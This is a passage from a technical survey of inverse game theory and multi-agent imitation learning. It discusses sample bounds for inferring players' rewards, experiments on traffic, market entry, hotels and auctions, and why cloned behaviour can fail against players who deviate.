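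A prediction can pass this test and still be inaccurate. A plain tally of the 476 days passes because its regret exactly equals the record's, but it gives probability zero to at least 15,908 outcomes, so its log loss becomes infinite the first time one of them occurs. The method's own predictions can also stay inaccurate with unlimited data, as they did for the hunters who always played Stag.

The bound also gives no guarantee about a game that differs from the recorded ones. When the observer learns from a family of games, the bound limits the average regret over games drawn at random in the same way as those in the record. If a town has just built a road, its new game was not drawn this way. Transfer rationality connects the old game to the new one, but no amount of data from the old game can show that the observer has assumed the right κ. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether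 a short record supports accurate predictions.

### Seven simulated drivers

For the routing game, Waugh and colleagues simulated drivers who mainly wanted short trips and cared slightly about fuel. They calculated a correlated equilibrium with nearly the highest possible total utility, drew observations from it and compared their own method with three others by log loss. The first was a tally of outcomes, smoothed so that no outcome had probability zero. The second was logistic regression, which bases an outcome's probability on its features without considering whether any driver would gain by switching. The third was a single-agent method that they trained separately for each driver.

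Their own method had the lowest log loss when observations were scarce. It came close to its best performance with only 16 observations, about a thousandth of the number of possible outcomes. With a sample that small, the theorem allows each average to be off by more than half its range, so the method did much better than its guarantee.

The tally eventually became more accurate than the method of Waugh and colleagues, but only after about 10,000 observations. A tally converges to the true frequencies with enough data. Their method can't, because it treats the drivers as indifferent between correlated equilibria, and these drivers followed one that was nearly best for the group. The rationality assumption is therefore slightly wrong here. It greatly improves predictions when observations are few, but limits how accurate they can become as more are collected.

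Waugh and colleagues then predicted traffic in four altered versions of the game. They could compare their method only with logistic regression, because a tally of the old outcomes can't be applied to new ones in general.

| New game | Logistic regression | Waugh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Added highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| Eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Petrol shortage | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks | 3.345 | 2.965 |

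The true distribution would have had a log loss of about 2.7 in each game. Logistic regression did worst, and the other method's advantage was largest, with the added highway and the eighth driver, the two changes that create new outcomes. In the petrol shortage the drivers' weights changed, which would mislead an observer who relied on a single estimate of the weights. The other method may have still worked because its condition covers all weights.

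The ranking of the two methods is more reliable than the size of the gap between them. The scale of the losses is unclear, because Waugh and colleagues report a loss of about 6.8 for a uniform guess in all four games, but a uniform guess over 16,384 outcomes should lose log₂ 16,384 = 14 bits, and more when the game has an extra route or driver. The test was also easy in that the observer measured exactly the features that the simulated drivers' preferences depended on.

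### Students entering a market

Human players provide a harder test because their utility functions are unknown. Waugh and colleagues used data from a Harvard laboratory, where groups of four students repeatedly decided whether to enter a market. An entrant earned 10 − kE on average, where E was the number of entrants and k was a fixed number that the students didn't know. Staying out earned zero on average. If k is 4, for example, a lone entrant earns 6, while four entrants lose 6 each. If the other three students each enter half the time in this example, entering also earns zero on average.

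Each student played ten games of fifty rounds and earned money in proportion to their total payoff. After every round they saw what they had earned and what the other choice would have earned. The experimenters drew k so that the equilibrium rate of entry was 50 percent on average, and they recorded 30,000 observations. Waugh and colleagues used only the last 25 rounds of each game, by which time they expected behaviour to have settled.

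They first gave each method a single feature, the true expected payoff. Their own method had the lowest log loss at every sample size, and logistic regression came second. The smoothed tally did only slightly better than a uniform guess, which has a log loss of 4 bits because the game has 16 outcomes. Logistic regression used the same payoffs but had a larger loss than their method, which suggests that what each student could gain by switching helps predict play in a way that an outcome's payoffs alone don't.

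They then added features that summarise the game so far: how often the players had entered, their average reward and how much rewards had varied, with versions that give recent rounds more weight. Both feature-based methods improved considerably, and the gap between them narrowed. Logistic regression now did better on small samples, and Waugh and colleagues' method overtook it only with more data.

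Considering deviations doesn't always help when data are scarce. Waugh and colleagues suggest that the history features already capture much of the students' strategic behaviour. If a student tends to enter after a round in which entering had a high payoff, a model can learn this without calculating regret. The number of weights may also matter. With four players and two actions there are eight deviations, so their method has eight weights per feature, while logistic regression has one. The theorem suggests that extra features require few extra observations, but it concerns regret, and this experiment measured log loss.

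### Hotel chains in Texas

For a case outside the laboratory, Waugh and colleagues used the mid-scale hotel market that Suzuki had studied. Tax records from 40 Texas counties over fifteen years gave them 2,205 observations. In each observation, six hotel chains could each open a hotel, close one or do nothing, so there were 3⁶ = 729 possible outcomes. The features included a county's population, income, transport links, tax rates and zoning rules. Each chain received a share of the county's features in proportion to its share of the hotels there.

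The record is larger than in the routing experiment, but in over 80 percent of the observations no chain acted. That leaves the observer at most about 440 observations from which to learn which chain acts. More than one chain acted in less than 3 percent of all observations. A smoothed tally is therefore a respectable baseline, since it soon gives a high probability to no chain acting.

Here the method matched both the record's regret for each deviation and the players' average features. The table shows how much lower each method's log loss was than the tally's on held-out observations.

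| Method | All observations | When at least one chain acted |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Single-agent method | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Waugh and colleagues | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The methods did equally well, within the margin of error, when they had to predict only whether any chain would act. The differences between them come entirely from predicting which chain acts, where we would expect strategic considerations to matter. Regulatory features, by contrast, helped logistic regression predict whether any chain would act, but removing them from the regret calculation made no significant difference to predicting which one.

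The improvement is modest. The held-out observations came from the same state and period as the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would predict the chains' response to a change such as a new zoning law. The result is still useful evidence that deviations carry information about real firms, whose utilities the observer had to approximate with the available features.

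### Recovering rewards takes more data

Recovering the rewards themselves is a harder statistical problem, because the observer must infer them from how often players choose each action, and some actions are rare.

At λ = 1, for example, the two noisy hunters each play Hare about 6 percent of the time. Suppose the observer knows the partner's exact frequencies and the value x = 3 of matching a partner who plays Stag, and has to estimate only y, the value of matching a partner who plays Hare. In 100 rounds, the hunter should play Hare about six times, but could easily do so three or nine times by chance. Three would give an estimate of about −11 for y and nine would give about 8.6, although the true value is 1. The estimates vary this much because the partner seldom plays Hare, so the observer has to divide any error in the hunter's measured behaviour by 0.06. Estimating y to within 1 would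 take roughly 20,000 rounds, whereas estimating x to within 1 would take roughly 80 if y were known instead.

Known features and zero-sum payoffs make the problem more manageable. For a one-shot game with m actions for one player and n for the other, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* proves that after N rounds the squared error, added up over the whole payoff table, is of order

(m² + n² + (m + n) log(1/δ)) / N

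This requires the rank condition to hold and the errors in the estimated action frequencies to be small compared with the frequency of the rarest action. When m = n, the total grows in proportion to the number of entries in the table, so the average error per entry need not grow with the table's size. But larger action sets tend to contain rarer actions, which increase the constant that the formula leaves out.

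Virk and colleagues prove a similar rate when the noise level is unknown, provided that every action has at least some minimum probability. They simulated 10,000 rounds of games with ten actions per player and five features. Their method's estimated weights had an average error of 0.124, where the true weights had a total length of 1. Standard estimation had an error of 0.140 with the correct noise level, 0.503 when it assumed half the true level, and 1.045 when it assumed twice the true level. Their method avoids these larger errors because it uses the known total length of the weights. At the rate they prove, reducing the 0.124 error tenfold would take about a million rounds, even in a game with only 100 outcomes.

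The cost rises further in Markov games without known features. For two noisy players, Freihaut and Ramponi give a sufficient number of samples of order

γ²R²_max · |S||A||B| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴_min)

up to logarithmic factors. |S| is the number of states, |A| and |B| are the players' numbers of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward per step and Δ_min is the probability of the rarest action in any state. The formula omits constants, so it shows how the requirement grows and can't give an actual number. Halving Δ_min multiplies the bound by 16. At the hunters' 6 percent, it is about 5,000 times as large as it would be if both actions were equally common.

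With more players, the product |A||B| becomes the product of all their action counts. An earlier version of Freihaut and Ramponi's paper includes this product in a bound for players who follow a Nash equilibrium without randomising. For seven players with four actions each, the product is 16,384 for every state. Adding an eighth player multiplies it by four, whereas the same change increased the regret bound of Waugh and colleagues only from 476 to 482. Freihaut and Ramponi's earlier bound has no term for rare actions, because the observer doesn't need to estimate how often players take an action if they always or never take it. But the observer also learns much less about the rewards from such play.

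The two bounds differ partly because they assume the observer starts with different information. Waugh and colleagues assume that the observer knows the rules and can calculate the features of any outcome. Freihaut and Ramponi also require the observer to learn how each joint action changes the state. They assume a generative model, a simulator that the observer can start in any state with any joint action, and they divide the samples evenly among all combinations. Someone watching real drivers can't do this, and may never see a dangerous combination of actions, such as one that causes a crash. Freihaut and Ramponi also prove only that this many samples are enough, so a better method might need fewer.

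Even with all these samples, the observer may not find the players' actual rewards. Every reward in the estimated feasible set is guaranteed to lead to play that is within ε of an equilibrium under at least one reward in the true feasible set, and the same holds with the two sets swapped. An observer who wants only to reproduce equilibrium play can try to do so without estimating rewards, and *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, by Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, derives how much data this takes.

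### What keeps the samples small

The method of Waugh and colleagues relies mostly on known features. They let the observer calculate what would have happened on the routes that drivers didn't take, and they connect outcomes that occurred with outcomes that didn't. If the observer had no features and treated each of the 16,384 outcomes separately, the formula would still give only 892 days, because the number of features appears inside a logarithm. But the permitted error is multiplied by the total size of 16,384 weights, so the bound that covers all weights would guarantee almost nothing. The observer also couldn't learn anything about the value of one outcome from another.

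The observer must therefore choose a few features that describe what the players care about, and the theorem can't show whether the choice was right. If some drivers avoid a route because it passes an ex-partner's house, 476 days are enough to estimate their regret in time and fuel, but not to discover this motive.

Assuming that all players share the same weights helps the observer fit a model or predict a newcomer's behaviour, but it matters less for the regret bound. If each driver had separate weights, a deviation would still change only that driver's four features, so the observer would still need 336 averages. In the hotel experiment, Waugh and colleagues used the same deviation weights for every chain, which added 156 parameters to the model instead of the 936 that separate weights would have added. They acknowledge that the chains aren't identical, but they had at most 440 observations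 of any one chain acting, so they accepted a somewhat inaccurate description of each chain in order to pool the data from all of them.

Play must also be stationary, meaning that the observations come independently from one fixed pattern. Commuters are unlikely to choose a route afresh every morning. If they chose once every five working days, 476 days would contain only about 95 independent choices, and the guaranteed error would rise from 0.1 to 0.22. If their behaviour is still changing, a longer record may not help, because it averages their old habits with their current ones. Leaving out the early rounds, as in the market-entry experiment, reduces this problem but discards half the data. Drivers may have no settled behaviour to record soon after a new road opens.

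## When does copied behaviour fail against players who respond to it?

Copying actions without inferring motives works well with a single agent, given enough data. With several agents, it can fail even if the copy exactly matches an unlimited record of their play, because a record of equilibrium play doesn't show how the players would have responded if one of them had deviated.

### A response that nobody recorded

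A trapper lives across a river from a neighbour. Each day the neighbour can stay at home and gain nothing, or cross the river to raid the traps. If the neighbour raids, the trapper can confront the neighbour, who must then hand over one hare, or ignore the raid and lose three. The trapper gains whatever the neighbour loses. The trapper always confronts raiders and the neighbour knows it, so the neighbour stays at home every day.

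An observer clones both. The copied neighbour stays at home, as the original did. The copied trapper has no recorded response to a raid, so it picks one at random. Someone who crosses the river then loses one hare half the time and gains three half the time, for an average gain of one hare. The Nash gap is therefore 1, although the copy matches the original in every recorded situation.

A longer record wouldn't help, and neither would a cleverer algorithm. Suppose the observer doesn't know the payoffs and considers a second game in which the two payoffs for raiding are swapped. The trapper in that game ignores raiders, the neighbour again stays at home, and the record looks the same. A copy that confronts raiders with probability p lets them gain 3 − 4p on average in the first game and 4p − 1 in the second. Both are 1 when p = 1/2, and any other p makes one of them larger. So no method can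 guarantee a gap below 1 from this record. (An observer who knew that both players care only about hares could work out that the trapper should confront raiders, which is one reason to infer motives instead of copying actions.)

The losses also add up over time. If the neighbour can raid every day of a 100-day season and the copy never adapts, the total gap is 100.

### Value and regret

Tang and colleagues distinguish two gaps that an imitator might try to close. The value gap is the most that any player loses if everyone follows the copy instead of the original. The regret gap is the copy's regret minus the original's. For the trapper and the neighbour, the value gap is 0 and the regret gap is 1. If a new version of a navigation app has a value gap of zero, drivers who follow it do as well as they did with the old one. They have no more reason to ignore it than they had to ignore the old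 one if the regret gap is also zero.

To see where the two aims part, we can split the gain from deviating against the copy into three differences:

- the deviator's payoff against the copy, minus the same deviator's payoff against the original: 1 − (−1) = 2
- the deviator's payoff against the original, minus the payoff from not deviating: −1 − 0 = −1
- the payoff from not deviating under the original, minus the same payoff under the copy: 0 − 0 = 0

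These differences add up to the raider's gain of 1. Ordinary imitation methods reduce the last difference, and the second depends only on the original players. The first depends on what the original would have done after the deviation, which the record may not contain.

With a single agent, the regret gap between the copy and the original equals the value gap. Any deviation is another policy, so both regrets are measured against the same best policy, and their difference is the difference in value. With several players, what a player can earn by deviating depends on whether the others are copies, so the two gaps can differ.

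Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap can grow with the length of the game even if the copy visits the same states and takes the same actions as the original, equally often. In their example, the two players always receive the same reward, and the recorded path gives them none. If the first player deviates at the start, the game moves to an unrecorded state. From there, the first player can gain nothing under the original's recommendations, but under the copy's can deviate once more and reach a path that gives a reward of 1 per step. The regret is H − 2 in a game of H steps, or 98 in a game of 100 steps. Deviating benefits both players because they share the reward, but the copy still fails if the aim is to give recommendations that no player has a reason to ignore.

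A low regret gap doesn't guarantee a low value gap either. The two hunters have no regret whether both play Stag or both play Hare, but they get more value when both play Stag. Matching regret implies matching value only if the regrets match under every possible reward function and the players may use any deviation.

To control regret, Tang and colleagues need a source for the missing responses. They first assume that the original players visit every state with a frequency of at least β, and that a single action can change an original player's later payoff by at most u. If the cloning error is ε, the regret gap is at most of order εuH/β. Since the frequencies add up to one, 1/β is at least the number of states and can be far larger. Their algorithm MALICE removes β from this formula by giving more weight to recorded states that a deviator would visit more often. Another algorithm, BLADES,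 doesn't need the original players to have visited every state, because it queries them about what they would do in the states that deviations lead to.

Tang and colleagues ran no experiments. Both algorithms loop over every possible deviation, and with ten states and two actions, each player has 2²⁰ deviations, or about a million. The formulas also don't show how many observations it takes to make ε small.

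### How much of the game does the record cover?

Freihaut and colleagues give that number for two-player zero-sum Markov games in *Learning Equilibria from Data*. They assume that the recorded players follow a Nash equilibrium, but not that those players visit every state. Whether the copy fails depends on whether the record covers the states that an opponent exploiting the copy would want to reach.

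Suppose μᴱ and νᴱ are the original policies of the two players and μ̂ and ν̂ are the copies. Find a policy μ that does best against the copy ν̂, and let it play against the original νᴱ. For each state, divide how often this pair visits it by how often the original pair does. The largest of these ratios measures how badly the record covers the states that this exploiter would reach. The deviation concentrability coefficient adds the corresponding ratio for the other player:

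C(μ̂, ν̂) = max over μ, s of d(s; μ, νᴱ)/d(s; μᴱ, νᴱ) + max over ν, s of d(s; μᴱ, ν)/d(s; μᴱ, νᴱ)

Here d(s; μ, ν) is the discounted frequency with which the policies μ and ν visit state s. The first maximum is over the best responses μ to ν̂, and the second is over the best responses ν to μ̂.

The best response to the copied trapper is to raid. Raids never occur in the record, so the ratio is infinite. Now suppose that fog makes the neighbour stray across the river on 1 percent of days. A deliberate raider crosses every day, 100 times as often, so the ratio is 100. After 300 days, there is about a 95 percent chance that the record contains at least one of the trapper's responses to a crossing. One is enough to correct the copy, because this trapper always responds in the same way.

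For N recorded trajectories, |S| states and at most A actions per player, Freihaut and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

Nash gap ≤ C(μ̂, ν̂) · 8/(1 − γ)² · √(|S| A log²(2|S|/δ) / N)

The proof first bounds the exploiter's gain by the copying errors in the states the exploiter visits. The errors in the states the original players visited can be measured from the record, and multiplying them by C bounds the errors in the states the exploiter visits. Doubling C quadruples the number of trajectories needed for the same guarantee.

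The constants make the guarantee very weak in practice. With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, 95 percent confidence and perfect coverage (both ratios equal to 1), guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 takes about 1.8 billion trajectories. The formula is more useful for showing what makes copying hard than for planning a study.

When coverage fails completely, no method that uses only a fixed record is reliable. For every such method, Freihaut and colleagues construct a game in which the expected Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ), even with unlimited data. In the earlier example by Tang and colleagues, a learner who knew how actions change the state could get back to states in the record. Here that knowledge doesn't help, because each combination of actions in the critical state leads to a different new state, and the record doesn't show which of these new states are safe.

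In this construction, a player can leave the recorded path without doing worse, even against the original opponent. The neighbour could do the same if a confronted raider lost nothing. But in the example a raider loses a hare to the original trapper, so crossing the river is a mistake against the original and helps the neighbour only against the copy. Is a record safe if it covers every deviation that would be sensible against the original players?

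*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut and colleagues, October 2025) shows that copied behaviour can fail however much data there is. Its counterexample has only three states. The second player chooses between a harmless state, where the original players always go, and a state where the two play a version of matching pennies that favours the first player. Choosing the second state is a mistake against the original first player. But the record never includes that state, so a copy of the first player may play badly enough there to make the choice profitable. In such a game, every method that learns from a fixed record can have an expected gap of at least (H − 1)/60, regardless of the amount of data. This result also corrects a suggestion in the earlier paper that, with unlimited data, C for the copies would approach its value for the original players. The best response to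 the copied trapper is to raid, no matter how long the record is.

The relevant measure is therefore C_max, the largest coverage ratio over best responses to any policy that a copy might have. Any method that learns from a fixed record needs at least on the order of C_max/ε² observations to guarantee a gap of at most ε. To play the matching pennies state well, the learner may have to distinguish two versions whose payoffs differ by about ε. This takes about 1/ε² visits to the state, and the record contains only one visit in every C_max rounds. The lower bound also applies to MALICE, because reweighting a rare observation can't replace missing ones.

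Cloning needs at most on the order of C_max²/ε² observations, multiplied by factors that depend on the size of the game. This dependence on ε is the best possible for a fixed record, so a more sophisticated algorithm could improve only the other factors. C_max is hard to compute even in small grid games, so an observer often can't tell whether a record is good enough.

### What a query adds

The observer can learn how the trapper would respond to a raid by asking, "What would you do if somebody raided your traps?", but not by watching any number of days without one. In general, a query lets the observer choose the state, whereas a recording only shows states that the players reach through their equilibrium behaviour. It is hard to decide which states to ask about because the observer doesn't know the rewards and so can't work out what an exploiter would do.

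Freihaut and colleagues' first algorithm, MAIL-BRO, avoids this difficulty by assuming access to an oracle that returns a best response to any policy. In each round, the current copy plays against the oracle's best response to it. The algorithm picks a state that they reach, queries the original player for an action there, and updates the copy towards that action.

The second algorithm, MURMAIL, doesn't need the oracle. It trains an opponent to reach the states where the copy and the original differ most, on the grounds that an exploiter can gain only where they differ. The opponent's reward is the squared difference between the copy's and the original's action probabilities. MURMAIL can estimate this by sampling two independent actions from the original in the same state, then checking whether they match and how likely the copy was to choose them. But it has to train a new opponent whenever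 the copy changes.

MAIL-WARM, from the October paper, explores first and copies afterwards. It keeps one original player fixed and trains the other side to reach each state at each step of the game. The trained policies then play against the original player, and the algorithm clones that player's responses. MAIL-WARM may miss states that are very hard to reach, but an exploiter couldn't reach them often either. The number of training problems depends only on the size of the game, so the method needs far fewer queries than MURMAIL.

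| Method | What it needs | Order of data for a gap of ε | Increase for a gap ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | A record that covers deviations | C_max²/ε² | 100 times |
| MAIL-BRO | Queries and a best-response oracle | 1/ε⁴ | 10,000 times |
| MURMAIL | Queries | 1/ε⁸ | 100 million times |
| MAIL-WARM | Queries | 1/ε² | 100 times |

The table leaves out factors for the size and length of the game. No method with queries can improve on 1/ε² in general, because players may randomise, and estimating a probability to within ε takes about 1/ε² answers.

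In the May 2025 paper's experiments on the game from its impossibility proof, cloning failed when the record left out a critical state, while MURMAIL reduced the gap. When the record covered the critical states, cloning could need less data than MURMAIL. The October paper adds a race on a 3 × 3 grid with 72 states, in which the first player to reach the goal earns 1 and the other loses 1. There, the gap for cloning stopped shrinking even as data accumulated. It was smaller when the recorded players mixed several equilibria, because they then reached more of the states. Both query methods kept reducing the gap, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than MURMAIL. These games were small, and a computer that had calculated the equilibrium could answer any number of queries.

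Getting these answers from a human demonstrator is harder. The theorems assume that each answer is what the player would really do, but a trapper who has never met a raider may be wrong about how he would react. MAIL-WARM doesn't depend on hypothetical answers if the original player takes part in the exploratory games, but then somebody has to carry out the deviations, which for drivers at a crossing could mean deliberately driving at them.

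### Games in which copying is safer

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) examines when a low copying error implies a low Nash gap in games with any number of players. If the original players visit every state and the copy matches how often each action occurs in each state, the copy is identical to the original and the gap is zero.

Copied behaviour can match how often each state occurs and still fail against players who respond to it. In one counterexample, two players earn rewards when they choose the same action and lose 1 per step when they don't. The original players always choose the same action and the copies never do, but both pairs spend a third of their time in each of three states. The copies' Nash gap is at least 5/(3(1 − γ)), or about 16.7 when γ = 0.9. An observer who records only states, not actions, could fail to tell the two pairs apart even with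 full coverage.

An imperfect copy is hard to assess even when the observer knows all the payoffs and the size of the matching error. Bergerault and colleagues prove that it is PPAD-hard to calculate the smallest Nash gap that a copy with this error could have. This means that the problem is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, and researchers believe that no efficient algorithm exists for such problems.

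The favourable case is a game in which each original player has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. In a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidding one's true valuation is dominant. Errors in copying the other bidders give nobody a reason to bid differently. With n players, Bergerault and colleagues prove that

Nash gap ≤ 2nε/(1 − γ)²

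where ε is the average difference between the copy's action probabilities and the original's, added up over actions, for the player whose copy is worst. The average is over recorded states, so this guarantee doesn't require the record to cover the rest of the game. With two players, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the gap is at most 4, where the largest possible gap is 20. The trapper's neighbour has no dominant strategy, since staying at home is best only if the trapper is likely to confront raiders.

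Between these extremes, the risk depends on how much a player's best response changes when the other players' behaviour changes slightly. Bergerault and colleagues define δ(ε) as the largest change in a player's best response, on recorded states, that a copying error of ε in the other players can cause. The bound becomes (2nε + δ(ε))/(1 − γ)². For the neighbour, even ε = 0 allows a complete switch from staying to raiding, so δ(0) is 2, its maximum, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

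An experiment tested this in a game of tag on a 2 × 3 grid by adding noise to equilibrium policies. The Nash gap and δ tended to rise together as the copies got worse. When the original players were noisier, best responses changed less sharply. This agrees with the theory but doesn't prove that noise lowers the gap itself, because the bound is loose.

### Copying across similar states

All the impossibility results so far treat states as unrelated to one another, but a real trapper who confronts raiders at the bridge probably also confronts those who come by boat. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (February 2026) studies when a copy can use such similarities.

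It assumes a linear Markov game, in which a player's expected rewards and the chances of reaching each next state are linear in d known features of the state and action when the other players follow their original policies. The features must also be rich enough to describe the original policies. Coverage then requires only that the exploiter's average features be similar to combinations in the record, even if the exploiter's states don't appear there. The resulting coefficient is never larger than C_max, and it can be finite when C_max is infinite. The number of trajectories that cloning needs is proportional to d, to the square of this coefficient and to 1/ε².

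The choice of features is a compromise. If every state had the same features, any record would cover the whole game perfectly, but the copy would act the same during a raid as on a quiet day. Giving each state its own feature would bring back the earlier problem. And treating boats and bridges as similar doesn't help if the record contains no raids at all.

The paper tested three sets of features in the grid race. Cloning failed with 288 features, one for each state and action, and with 80 features based on the players' relative positions, although it fitted the recorded actions perfectly in both cases. With 262 features from a neural network, its Nash gap fell to zero. Cloning can therefore succeed when its features help it generalise, but a good fit to the recorded actions doesn't show whether they do.

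The paper provides a query algorithm for cases where coverage is poor. It sends the exploring player towards unfamiliar combinations of features, records the original opponent's responses and clones them. The number of queries is of order d⁴/ε², multiplied by factors that depend on the length of the game, and doesn't depend on the number of states. The algorithm reduced the gap with both feature sets for which cloning had failed, and did so faster with the smaller one.

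A version with neural networks learned noughts and crosses and Connect 4 by querying programs that play them perfectly. It reduced the Nash gap in noughts and crosses, but cloning did not. The gap is too hard to calculate in Connect 4, so the authors measured how often the copied first player won, since a perfect first player always wins.

| Opponent in Connect 4 | Cloning wins | Wins with queries |
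|---|---|---|
| Trained to exploit the copy | 0% | 21% |
| Perfect program with noise level 1 | 0% | 32% |
| Noise level 2 | 5% | 60% |
| Noise level 3 | 21% | 81% |
| Noise level 4 | 40% | 92% |
| Noise level 5 | 54% | 97% |

Queries helped against every opponent. But the copy made with queries still failed to win in 79 percent of its games against an opponent trained to exploit it, even though the program it had queried would always win from the same starting position. The size of the advantage also depended on the opponent. Against the weakest one, the copy made without queries won 54 percent of its games and the copy made with queries won 97 percent. Someone who saw only those results might not suspect that a stronger opponent would never lose to the copy made without queries.

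### When nobody can be asked

An observer who can't query the demonstrators can look for recordings in which something went wrong. Accidents, beginners and players who experiment lead to states that settled experts avoid. The observer needs to see how experts respond to these events, so a recording of a beginner playing an expert is more useful than one of beginners playing each other. Bergerault and colleagues suggest adding imperfect play to the expert data for a similar reason. Recordings of several equilibria can also help, although Freihaut and colleagues think it is rarely realistic to expect them.

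An observer who knows the rules can do a rough check without calculating C_max. They can list the states that one player could reach by deviating alone while the others follow their recorded policies, and see which are missing from the record. Some missing states may be harmless because nobody could gain by going there. In the others, the copy's response has to come from another source, such as similar states, known payoffs or a rule written by hand.

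The observer can also limit where the copy is used. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026), which studies very large populations of interchangeable players, distinguishes how far a copy is from being an equilibrium from how far it is from being a best response to the original players. These distances can differ. The copied neighbour does as well as possible against the original trapper, because the best choice is to stay at home and the record contains that choice. The copied trapper also loses nothing to the original neighbour, but only while the neighbour believes that the trapper will confront raiders. A neighbour who crosses once to test that belief has an even chance of bringing home three hares, which would be a reason to cross again.

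## Does watching an agent with different partners reveal its motives?

If the neighbour had crossed the river now and then, the observer would have seen how the trapper responds to raids. A new partner can fill gaps like this by creating situations that the old one never did. Watching the two noisy hunters together gave the observer one equation for two unknown payoffs, and watching one of them hunt with somebody else gives a second.

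### A second partner for the hunter

As before, x is what the hunter gains by matching a partner who plays Stag, and y by matching one who plays Hare. The regular partner gave the equation 0.9406x − 0.0594y = 2.762. Now suppose the same hunter meets a partner who tosses a coin, and plays Stag in 73.1 percent of those rounds. At λ = 1, the log odds of Stag equal its expected advantage, so

0.5x − 0.5y = log(0.731/0.269) = 1

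So x − y = 2. Substituting x = y + 2 into the earlier equation gives the true payoffs, x = 3 and y = 1. The observer can now predict that the hunter will play Stag 35 percent of the time with a partner who plays it 10 percent of the time. When the observer had seen the hunter with only one partner, the predictions ranged from 35 to over 99 percent.

For any two partners who play Stag at rates p₁ and p₂, subtracting one equation from the other gives

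x + y = (L₁ − L₂)/(p₁ − p₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the hunter's log odds of Stag with each partner. The sum x + y measures how strongly the hunter's choice depends on the partner's. A new partner does for the hunter what the diverted path did for the lone walker at the fork, by changing what an action leads to without changing what the agent wants.

The denominator shows why the partners should differ as much as possible. With only the regular partner, an observer who already knew x still needed roughly 20,000 rounds to estimate y to within 1. With the coin-tosser as the second partner, an observer can estimate both payoffs to within 1 from about 370 rounds, split evenly between the two partners. But if the second partner played Stag 90 percent of the time, the same 370 rounds would leave an error of up to about 19 in y.

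The calculation also assumes that the hunter knows how the new partner plays. A hunter who still expected 94 percent would play Stag as often as before. The observer would then find x + y = 0 and conclude that x = 2.76 and y = −2.76, the same wrong answer that separable payoffs gave. Leaving out the early rounds with each new partner is therefore safer.

Two equations in two unknowns fit perfectly even when the model is wrong, so a third partner helps test the model. If the hunter plays Stag much more or less than the predicted 35 percent of the time with the partner who plays it 10 percent of the time, some assumption has failed.

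### Taking the partner's place

An observer who joins the game as the agent's partner can choose the most informative strategy. The observer could estimate y to within 1 by always playing Hare for roughly 20 rounds, or estimate x equally well by always playing Stag for about 90.

*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) studies this kind of learning in games where a leader commits to a randomised strategy and a follower responds to it. The leader varies the strategy and watches the responses. Because the follower knows the strategy before choosing, the leader doesn't have to guess what the follower believes. The "blessing of bounded rationality" in the paper's subtitle is the noise in the follower's choices, which is informative for the same reason as a lone agent's errors. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025), the leader also acts to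 learn a noisy follower's costs.

Payments are another way to create new situations. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), a principal watches agents play an unknown game repeatedly, and can send them signals and pay them based on their actions. The paper assumes only that the agents learn well enough to have little regret, not that they are in equilibrium. In the hunter's case, suppose the partner always plays Stag and the observer pays the hunter for choosing Hare. The payment that makes the hunter choose each action half the time equals x, whatever the value of λ. So an observer who doesn't know how noisy the hunter is can still measure the payoffs in money.

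### Rewards that hold for any opponent

Most observers can't join the game or pay the players, so they need to know whether a reward learned from one set of opponents will still be right for another. Fu and colleagues' player-agnostic condition requires the best payoff a player could get, whatever the others do, to be nearly the same under the learned reward as under the true one.

This condition compares payoffs, not the actions that lead to them. Suppose an observer swapped the labels on the hunter's two actions and thought Hare earns 3p and Stag earns 1 − p against a partner who plays Stag with probability p. The observer would get the best payoff right against every partner but would almost always recommend the wrong action. This reward wouldn't fit a record of hunters who mostly play Stag, so an observer should also require that the reward explain the recorded play.

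Fu and colleagues say that the natural remedy is to record the same agent with the same reward against different opponents. They tested the alternative of restricting the form of the reward until play against one set of opponents is enough to determine it. Auctions suit this approach because the rules already specify most of a bidder's utility. In a first-price auction, the winner gets the item's value to them minus the price they pay, so the observer only has to infer that value.

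In the auction experiment described earlier, the four bidders' average valuations were initially 1, 1.33, 1.66 and 2. Fu and colleagues then lowered the averages of the first bidder's three rivals by 1 each. To make the payoffs smooth enough for their optimiser, they also let a higher bid raise a bidder's chance of winning without guaranteeing a win. Of two bids that differed by 1, the higher was only about 2.7 times as likely to win.

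The valuation model had one unknown, the first bidder's average valuation, while the neural network could represent many different utility functions. For each model, the researchers calculated the equilibrium with the inferred utility in place of the bidder's own. The clone kept the old bidding rule while its rivals adjusted to it. The table shows the first bidder's average payoff, with the percentage of the equilibrium payoff in brackets, and includes results from the old auction.

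| First bidder's strategy | Old auction | New auction |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with the true valuation | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Equilibrium with the inferred valuation | 0.252 (98%) | 0.458 (99%) |
| Old bidding rule | 0.208 (81%) | 0.386 (83%) |
| Equilibrium with the neural utility | 0.223 (87%) | 0.366 (79%) |

The neural utility was more flexible but transferred worse. The old auction showed how the bidder behaved against one set of rivals in equilibrium, and many utility functions explain that behaviour. These functions can assign different values to winning at prices that seldom occurred, and the auction data can't identify which function is correct. When the rivals became weaker, the new equilibrium depended on those values. The same problem turned Chicken into a cooperative game. The valuation model avoided it because its formula covers every price, including those that never occurred.

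The experiment is less informative about cloning. Fu and colleagues attribute the clone's low payoff in the new auction to its failure to adjust to weaker rivals. But the clone earned about the same share of the equilibrium payoff in the old auction, where its rule should have been right. They also suggest that the bidder should have bid more aggressively against weaker rivals, but in an ordinary first-price auction a bidder would usually bid less, since a lower bid is enough to win.

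The valuation model works only if bidders want nothing except the item at a good price. If a bidder also enjoys making a particular rival lose, an observer using the model would mistake the higher bids for a higher valuation, and would predict them against every other rival too. The observer has to watch the bidder with different rivals to separate these motives.

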